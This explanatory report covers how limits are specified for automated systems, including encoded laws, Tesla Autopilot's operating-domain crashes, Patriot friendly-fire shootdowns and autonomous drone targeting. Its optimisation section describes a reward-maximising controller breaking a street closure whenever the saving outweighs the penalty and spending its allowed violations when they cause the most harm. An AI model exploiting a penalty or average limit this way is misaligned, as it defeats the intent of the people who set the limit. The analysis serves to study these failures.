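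Shay and colleagues told some students to implement the letter of the law and others to implement its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, which reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. After the exercise, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would accept if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

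The experiment is weaker evidence about driverless cars than it may appear, because a program that only has to obey the speed limit doesn't have to count offences, as one that punishes speeding does. But some ambiguity remains. On hills, the Prius went over the limit even with its cruise control set to exactly that speed. Someone therefore has to decide whether a car that must obey a 50 mph limit may briefly reach 51 on a descent or must aim for 47 to be safe. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, cites the study as an example of real conditions making it harder to specify what a machine should do.

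*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that people created many laws on the implicit assumption that they would be enforced with leniency and discretion. Automating such a law to the letter therefore changes it. Red-light cameras, for example, often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and somebody had to choose its length. At the 2013 conference, Hartzog, a law professor, and three West Point researchers had warned against leaving these decisions to outside contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even details that look minor.

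Pairing programmers with law students did not prevent errors in *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), which used a harder text, an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Fifteen teams each turned the excerpt into a tool for advising the public. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams produced tools that mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors.

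Legal review helped in one study, but a legal partner did little in the other, and the reason is unclear. The bankruptcy excerpt left more room for interpretation than a speed limit does. Reviewers had also settled the doubtful points in the speed-limit specification before anyone wrote code, whereas the mixed teams had to settle theirs as they worked. Both studies used students working briefly on an unfamiliar task, so their error rates may not apply to a company with years to develop a product. Escher's participants also could not see their own mistakes, which is more worrying because a team that believes it has encoded a rule correctly has no reason to check it again.

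Engineers who encode rules with mathematical logic face the same choices. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project to formalise the UK's Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words, for unmanned aircraft. The researchers formalised only a few short passages, such as the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right. Another group had to define "endanger" for a German rule on overtaking, just as someone would have to define "cutting in" for the British one. Once they have such a definition, engineers can write a limit like this:

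□ distance(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min

The box means "at all times from now on". The formula is unambiguous, and software can check a model of the vehicle against it. But somebody still has to choose d_min, and a proof that the vehicle always stays at least 2 metres away is of little use if people wanted 5 metres.

Nay proposes the opposite, giving language models broad legal standards instead of exact rules. An example is fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone like a financial adviser to act in the client's interest. Courts have interpreted these standards in thousands of cases, so a model may be able to apply them to situations that nobody listed. In Nay's test, based on court opinions, OpenAI's latest model in early 2023 was right 78% of the time, compared with 27% for a model from 2020. A standard avoids errors such as a rectangle drawn in the wrong place. But nobody can check in advance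 how the model will apply it, so an exact rule is better when the limit is as definite as a closed street.

### When the goal outweighs the limit

There are two common ways to build a limit into a controller that maximises a score. Let R be the reward for a day's work and C the number of times the vans enter the closed street. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. The designers can set a limit d on the expected number of violations:

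maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Or they can subtract a penalty λ for each violation:

maximise E[R] − λE[C]

The first is a constrained problem, in which the designers choose how many violations to allow. The second is a penalised problem, in which they set a penalty for each violation and the vans commit one whenever the gain outweighs the penalty.

Suppose the fleet makes 100 trips a day while the street is closed, and could shorten each one by driving through it. The shortcut saves 2 minutes on 80 of the trips, 6 minutes on 15 and 20 minutes on the remaining 5. Each minute saved earns one point. With a penalty of λ points for each use of the shortcut, a van takes it whenever it saves more than λ minutes.

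| Penalty λ | Entries per day | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 350 |
| 5 | 20 | 190 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

In general, breaking a rule pays when

λ < ΔR / ΔC

where ΔR is the extra reward from breaking it and ΔC the extra violations. To keep every van out, λ has to be above 20, the largest saving on any trip. The designers therefore need to know the greatest temptation the vans will ever face.

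If roadworks double all the savings, to 4, 12 and 40 minutes, the fleet makes 20 entries a day under a penalty of 10, up from 5. A penalty of 25, which had kept every van out, now allows 5. A constraint of d = 5 would still limit the fleet to 5 entries, and d = 0 would still allow none, provided that the controller solves the new problem correctly. The delivery robot's collision penalty failed for the same reason when its usual path became slower.

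The two methods are closely related. On an ordinary day, any penalty between 6 and 20 produces the same behaviour as a limit of 5 entries. Many training methods for constrained problems use this fact and search for the right penalty automatically, by raising λ when there are too many violations and lowering it when there are fewer than the limit allows:

new λ = λ + η × (violations − d), but never below zero

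Here η sets the size of each adjustment. If λ starts at 5, the vans enter 20 times, the limit is 5 and η = 0.3, the new penalty is 5 + 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 9.5. With that penalty the vans enter 5 times and the adjustment stops. But if the designers then fix the penalty at 9.5 and send the vans out, they have a penalised controller again, and the roadworks will bring entries back to 20.

Some limits do not correspond to any penalty. Suppose the limit is 10 entries. A penalty slightly below 6 results in 20 entries, and one slightly above 6 results in 5. At exactly 6, the vans do equally well using the street or avoiding it on the 15 middle trips, so the penalty does not determine which they do. The designers would have to add a rule, such as choosing at random which of those trips may use the street.

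A constraint on average cost has a more serious weakness: it permits individual violations. A limit of 5 entries a day allows 950 over a school year of 190 days. It also allows a fleet to stay out for nine days and enter 50 times on the tenth. Because the controller maximises reward, it will use the permitted entries when they gain the most reward. If the surrounding roads are slowest when parents are dropping off their children, the 20-minute savings will come when the street is most crowded. An entry then adds no more to the count C than one when the street is empty.

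Discounting can weaken the limit further, because in constrained problems designers commonly discount later violations as well as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 200 steps into a trip counts about 13% as much as one at the start (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Limiting the probability of a violation on each trip is stricter than limiting an average over the whole fleet, but a violation can still become likely over many trips. If each trip independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Only an average of zero rules out every violation, because C is never negative and other trips therefore cannot offset one. However, testing cannot establish that the true rate is zero. After 1,000 trips without a violation, a rate as high as about 0.3% is still consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

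A hard constraint removes the forbidden action from the list before the controller compares scores, so no saving, however large, can justify entering the street. Most people would expect a street closure to work this way, but the constraint depends on the van detecting that the street is closed, and it can leave the controller with no permitted action. For example, a van that is halfway down the street at 8:15 breaks the rule whether it stops, reverses or drives on. The designers have to specify which of these it should do, and may add a runtime monitor, a separate check that detects the limit and triggers the response.

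### The operational design domain

The 2021 edition of the standard J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road and traffic. SAE International, an engineering association, published the edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

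ISO 34503 (2023) specifies how to describe an operational design domain (ODD) for the more automated systems. It sorts the conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. For example, an ODD might cover divided highways without junctions, in daylight or darkness, with no snow, at up to 130 km/h.

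A written restriction such as "no heavy rain" still has to be encoded. The car needs a threshold in millimetres per hour and a sensor that can measure rainfall, or it will not detect that it has left its operating domain. A list of restrictions must also specify how to treat conditions it doesn't mention. If the designers treat them as permitted, the domain includes unlisted hazards such as smoke across the road. If they treat them as forbidden, the car may refuse to drive past a harmless street fair.

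Under J3016, responsibility for enforcing the operational design domain (ODD) also depends on the level of automation. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all the driving within its ODD and must prevent anyone from using it outside that domain. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Its ODD is limited too, as at every level from 1 to 4, but the driver decides whether switching the system on is appropriate. A manufacturer can therefore design a Level 2 feature for certain roads, say so in the manual, and still let drivers use it on any road.

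### Tesla's Autopilot: a limit left in the manual

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that Tesla introduced in 2015. One part, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane, and another controls its speed. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer on highways and limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and there is no cross traffic. The car did not enforce this restriction, so drivers could switch Autosteer on wherever the car could detect suitable lane markings.

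On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway with junctions near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer without braking, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

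The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. In 2017, it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

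A similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before a collision with a truck that had pulled out across a divided highway. The car went under the trailer at about 69 mph, killing the driver. This time, the NTSB found that Tesla had contributed to the crash by failing to limit where drivers could use the system. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that regulates vehicle safety, for having no way to check whether manufacturers had such safeguards.

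Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver determines where using it is acceptable. J3016 partly supports this, since it leaves that decision to the driver, but it also treats a Level 2 system's domain as limited, and Tesla's own manual described the limits. The stronger, practical objection is that Tesla's reply relies on the driver's judgement to enforce the restriction, when the NTSB had found that drivers were relying too much on the system. A driver at Williston who was no longer watching the road was unlikely to notice that it had junctions.

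The restriction was also technically feasible. In 2017, General Motors introduced Super Cruise, which drivers could use only on divided, limited-access highways that the company had mapped. The same approach would have kept Autosteer off at both Williston and Delray Beach. It would not have prevented every fatal crash. In March 2018, a Model X using Autopilot steered into a barrier on a limited-access highway in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Tesla had designed the system for that kind of road.

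In both Florida crashes, the car met its specification and the harm still occurred. Tesla had not designed the car to respond reliably to vehicles crossing its path, and had not programmed it to prevent automated driving on roads with cross traffic. As at Warsaw, human errors were needed to expose the specification error. The truck drivers should have yielded, and the car drivers should have been watching the road.

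NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can force a recall. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall to settle the investigation. It sent the cars a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

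The NTSB had recommended preventing drivers from using Autosteer outside the stated conditions, but the update only made this harder. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

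Courts have had to decide how much responsibility remains with the driver. In April 2019, a Model S using Autopilot ran through a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should not have let him use Autopilot on that road. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

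Even drivers who had never opened the manual had seen the product's name, "Autopilot." In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used the term deceptively in its marketing.

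## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The system's software tracks objects the radar detects, classifies each one, and either recommends firing or fires without waiting for approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew in total.

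In both shootdowns, the Patriot system classified its target as an incoming missile. A Patriot battery's specification includes the software's definition of each kind of target, the codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and the orders on when the crew may fire.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at nearly 3 a.m. local time after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun descending towards the base when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

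The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The object now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as allowed by their rules of engagement, the military orders governing when and against what they could use force.

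An RAF board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, and three of them were errors in the battery's specification.

The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. It classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF answer. The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, adds that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand at the control station. Their battalion headquarters could reach them by voice but never told them to make the change.

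The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which in practice meant anything the software had labelled as one. The rules had no safeguard against a wrong label, and the board concluded that they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. It could send queries only in Mode 4, the encrypted mode. McCarthy explains that such codes normally arrive over a data link from battalion headquarters, but this battery had no link, so the crew would have had to get the codes some other way and type them in.

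It is less clear that Mode 1 would have saved the Tornado. The board thought a failed power supply was the most likely reason the aircraft did not respond to identification queries, and that failure might have disabled both modes.

The Tornado's IFF failure was a component fault, not a specification error. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Some power failures produced no cockpit warning, so the navigator, who checked the switches, could still have been unaware of the fault. The RAF had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but crews could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The board also found the instructions on IFF failure misleading.

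Other factors lay outside the software. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew could not see the wider picture of what was flying nearby. The people who planned the routes into Ali Al Salem had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Tornado's crew therefore flew into danger by following the published speeds and heights, which were in a sense another faulty specification.

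The Patriot crew also had only about one minute to decide. John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds, perhaps because he was counting from a later moment. Either way, the crew did not have time to consult headquarters through a radio relay. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

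The shootdown would still have occurred if only the battery had worked as specified, but not if the aircraft had done so too, because the board found that a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft would have prevented both the classification and the firing.

But the criteria treated the lack of a reply as evidence that an object was not friendly, which makes sense only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The assumption was therefore false, and people in the military had reason to know it. The specification error existed before the faulty power supply exposed it.

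### The Navy F/A-18

Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he flew one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary of the incident. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch.

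The batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same type can make the same error for the same reason. A report from a second battery adds much less evidence than a report from a different kind of sensor.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He describes the system tracking a ballistic missile where there was no object, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18.

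In Hawley's account, commanders kept the launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss because they wanted a second look at each target. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the battalion, the tactical director, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once. He either did not know the system would do this or forgot it under pressure.

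If Hawley is right, the arrangement meant to prevent another accident contained a specification error. Commanders wanted to prevent the system from firing until a person had decided to fire, but the restriction they put in place only prevented it from firing while the launchers were on standby. The two restrictions have the same effect until someone wants to make a launcher ready without firing it, which was impossible in automatic mode.

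In another analysis, a person approved the shot. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Center for Naval Analyses concluded in 2019 that the Patriot recommended firing and the operator agreed without independently examining the available information. The difference between the accounts is hard to resolve because the Army's board reports are classified. In all of them, the crews responded to a missile that did not exist. If interference created the false target, the first fault was in the sensing, and narrower target criteria might not have helped.

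### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

More broadly, the Defense Science Board criticized the Army for operating Patriot in a way that suited a different war. A crew under heavy missile attack has no time to examine each target, so the operating protocol was largely automatic and crews learned to trust the software. But in 30 days of fighting in Iraq, batteries had to deal with nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft), or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war.

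Patriot performed well as a missile defence. Its batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

US batteries therefore made nine correct engagements and two wrongful ones, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. The two losses amounted to 1 in 20,500 coalition flights, or about 0.005%. Even a very low error rate per flight can account for a large share of engagements when there are many flights and few real targets.

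Let N be the number of friendly sorties and M the number of enemy missiles. Let f be the probability that a battery wrongly engages an aircraft on any one sortie, and d the probability that it engages a real missile. The expected share of engagements that are wrongful is then about

fN / (fN + dM)

In Iraq, f was 2/41,000 and d was 1. Both stay fixed in the table, and only the traffic changes. All rows except the first are invented.

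| Situation | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft engaged | Wrongful share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| As much flying, heavy missile attack | 41,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Little flying, heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 900 | 0.05 | 0.005% |
| As much flying, one missile | 41,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The same criteria are almost harmless in the third situation, but in the fourth most firings are mistakes. The first two rows show that adding missiles does not save any aircraft. It does mean that a crew can trust the label "missile" more, and that the defenders gain more by firing quickly. An army expecting 900 missiles might accept the loss of two aircraft to stop them, but the same settings are hard to justify against nine missiles.

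The Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile was even less reliable. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, so US batteries engaged no real anti-radiation missiles during the campaign. They fired at only one target classified this way, the friendly Tornado.

These rates are rough because they rest on two events. Two errors could occur by chance if the expected number were anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, or a wrongful share of 3% to 45%. Not every flight passed near a battery, and if interference caused the F/A-18's loss, the error rate depends partly on how many radars operate close together. The Defense Science Board calculated that with 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

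To bring the wrongful share below 1% with the same traffic, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000 sorties, 22 times lower than in Iraq. Tighter criteria could achieve part of that reduction, but they might also cause batteries to miss a real missile of an unexpected type. Missing one is a serious risk under heavy attack, which helps explain why the programmers wanted criteria that covered missiles from around the world. In Iraq the danger to friendly aircraft was much greater, so the criteria should have been tightened.

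### Hawley's case for training

Hawley argues that the technology may be the easiest part of such a system to fix, and that the harder problem is the work left to people. His study began in 2004, when the general commanding the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each firing, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. A systems engineer told Hawley that the control logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode.

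That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews needed the automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles in time. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came away confident in the system. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying targets, but that developers never fully corrected the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". Hawley argues that an automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

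Hawley's explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, a tactical director who knew what "ready" meant in automatic mode would probably not have given the order. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an incoming missile, received no IFF response, could not see the wider airspace and had at most a minute to decide. Training on false alarms might have led them to wait long enough for the software to reclassify the target, but waiting would have been hard for people who believed they were about to be hit. If the software's criteria for identifying missiles had been based on Iraq's weapons, the symbol might never have appeared.

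Somebody still had to decide to narrow the criteria, and seeing the need required the kind of software expertise that Hawley says the Army neglected. He does not mainly blame the operators either, but traces their mistakes to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Hawley and the RAF board therefore disagree less than they seem to. The criteria caused the wrong classification, and the training and the operators' role made it unlikely that anybody would catch it.

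A later test did not separate the two explanations. The Army revised Patriot's software extensively, partly to correct faults that had contributed to the shootdowns, and tested it in a large exercise. Hawley's team found that simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. This suggests that new software was not enough. But the crews had not reached the standard their training was meant to achieve, and Hawley warns that in such cases one cannot tell whether the results reflect the system or its users.

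### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for seeking approval to be practical, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested. He reported in 2017 that similar limits still applied.

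In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, protected corridors for returning aircraft, better information sharing between air-defence systems and more control for operators. The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley found that it had not lengthened the training much.

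To reduce the risk of friendly fire, the Army also began requiring crews to use manual mode when engaging aircraft, according to Brookings. Crews could still choose automatic mode for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and the Army's manual noted that they typically did. But this restriction depends on how the system classifies a target. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the rule for aircraft would not have applied to either.

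### Later friendly-fire cases

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed just behind the other. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew mistook the aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier and its escorts.

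The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found problems similar to those of 2003. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently, and Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours that evening. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the people on watch believed both were working. The system showed the jets as "unknown". The Washington Times (2025) adds that new operators had just come on shift and did not know about the IFF fault. An aircrew radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer responsible did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

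The investigators put more weight on human error than the RAF board had. They held the ship's captain responsible and judged the decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, effective backup on the cruiser and cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The software was also at fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting this and other defects in its ships' combat system.

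Most of this was component failure and human error, since a working IFF would have identified the jets. There may also have been a specification error. According to Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, ships under that night's level of alert were supposed to engage anything they could not positively identify as friendly. Like Patriot's criteria, such a rule relies on friendly aircraft showing up as friendly.

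The mix of traffic also mattered. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night. It engaged at least six targets, including the two jets, so up to a third were its own aircraft.

Friendly fire also destroyed three US F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) takes the number from the Congressional Research Service, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributes the incident to Kuwaiti forces. The count does not show whether target criteria, IFF or the people who fired were at fault. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of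 Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary military finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

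## What happens when a weapon selects its own target?

Some weapons search for targets, choose one and attack it without anyone approving the choice. Patriot could do this in automatic mode, but its crew sat at the controls and its targets flew towards it. A drone may search for targets many kilometres from anyone who could stop it. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose location nobody knew at launch, as InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) notes.

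In Ukraine, people still choose most targets. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that earlier AI-equipped drones use AI only for the last stage of an attack, after a remote pilot has picked the target. A fully autonomous drone makes the final selection itself. Strikes also go wrong in a different way when people choose targets from data that an AI system supplied. The error then lies in the data or in how carefully somebody checked it, and the person giving the order could still have refused.

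### What the weapon has to be told

A weapon that selects its own targets needs a target definition, an area, a time window and a list of conditions for not attacking. For a drone hunting armoured vehicles, the specification might read:

attack x at time t only if
- x belongs to a listed target type, with confidence of at least c
- x is inside zone Z
- t is between t₀ and t₁
- no condition on the no-attack list holds

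The no-attack list might include a person within 100 metres or a red cross on the vehicle. The drone needs only a clock to check the time, but checking all the other conditions depends on what it can sense.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering account by a Swedish software company, describes how one such drone works. A small neural network examines 30 camera frames a second, labels the objects it recognises and draws a box around each. The software then estimates how far away each object is from its apparent size:

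distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

The drone stores the dimensions of every target type it supports, so it uses an object's label to look up its real height. It scores all the objects with a weighted formula and pursues the one with the highest score. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the target's last observed position and looks again.

In field tests, single distance estimates were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging over many frames brought the estimated position to within one or two metres of the true one. Averaging does not help if the label is wrong. If the software mistakes a van 2 metres high for a missile launcher 3 metres high, it will place the van at 1.5 times its true distance, so a van at 400 metres appears to be at 600. If the zone begins at 500 metres, this one mistake lets a civilian vehicle outside the zone pass both the target check and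 the area check in the specification.

A ranking also has a top entry even when no target on it is worth attacking. The drone therefore needs a minimum score, or some other rule for when to return without attacking.

### Why the law of war is hard to turn into a sensor test

Anyone who plans an attack has three main duties under the law of war. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts these principles.

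A camera can measure what an object looks like, but telling military targets from civilian ones often depends on what people are using them for. A tank is military by its nature. A petrol station is normally civilian but can become a military objective if an army refuels there, and the pumps look the same in both cases. A soldier who has just surrendered may look much as he did a minute earlier. A confidence of 95% for "truck" measures how well the image fits the label and does not indicate who is driving.

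Proportionality compares a harm with a gain, much like the weighted scores that controllers already use, but there is no agreed unit for converting civilian lives into military advantage. The advantage also depends on a plan that the drone doesn't have. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable while an enemy column is approaching it and almost worthless an hour later. A commander could set a limit in advance, such as the highest expected civilian toll acceptable for each type of target, and the drone could compare its own estimate with that limit. The commander would then be making the legal judgement, which would hold only while the target was as valuable as the commander had assumed.

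The drone would still have to estimate the toll. Suppose civilians are close to the target on 30% of attacks, and the drone's camera notices them 80% of the time when they are there, with no false alarms. If it sees nobody, the probability that somebody is there anyway is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Suppose there is a 30% chance that people are at the target. If the camera notices people only half the time at night, there is still about an 18% chance that someone is there when it detects no one. If the people would be inside a building, where the camera never sees them, the chance stays at 30%. "No person detected" is a proxy for "no person present", and it is least reliable where people have taken shelter.

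Which precautions are feasible also depends on the alternatives. A commander might wait, send a second drone to look, use a smaller warhead or warn the residents, but a drone can only compare the actions available to it. Its checks can also go out of date. A drone flying one kilometre to a remembered position at 20 metres per second, roughly the speed in Scaleout's account, takes 50 seconds, which is long enough for a bus to arrive there.

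People can settle many of these questions before launch, and most serious proposals for lawful autonomous weapons depend on their doing so.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

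The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft. According to the investigators, operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and left the exact target to its software, which "most likely" chose the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to the tanks and exploded near people sheltering below.

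The drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. Its data was unencrypted, so the investigators could read it. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They also found code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that its makers had trained it in virtual reality.

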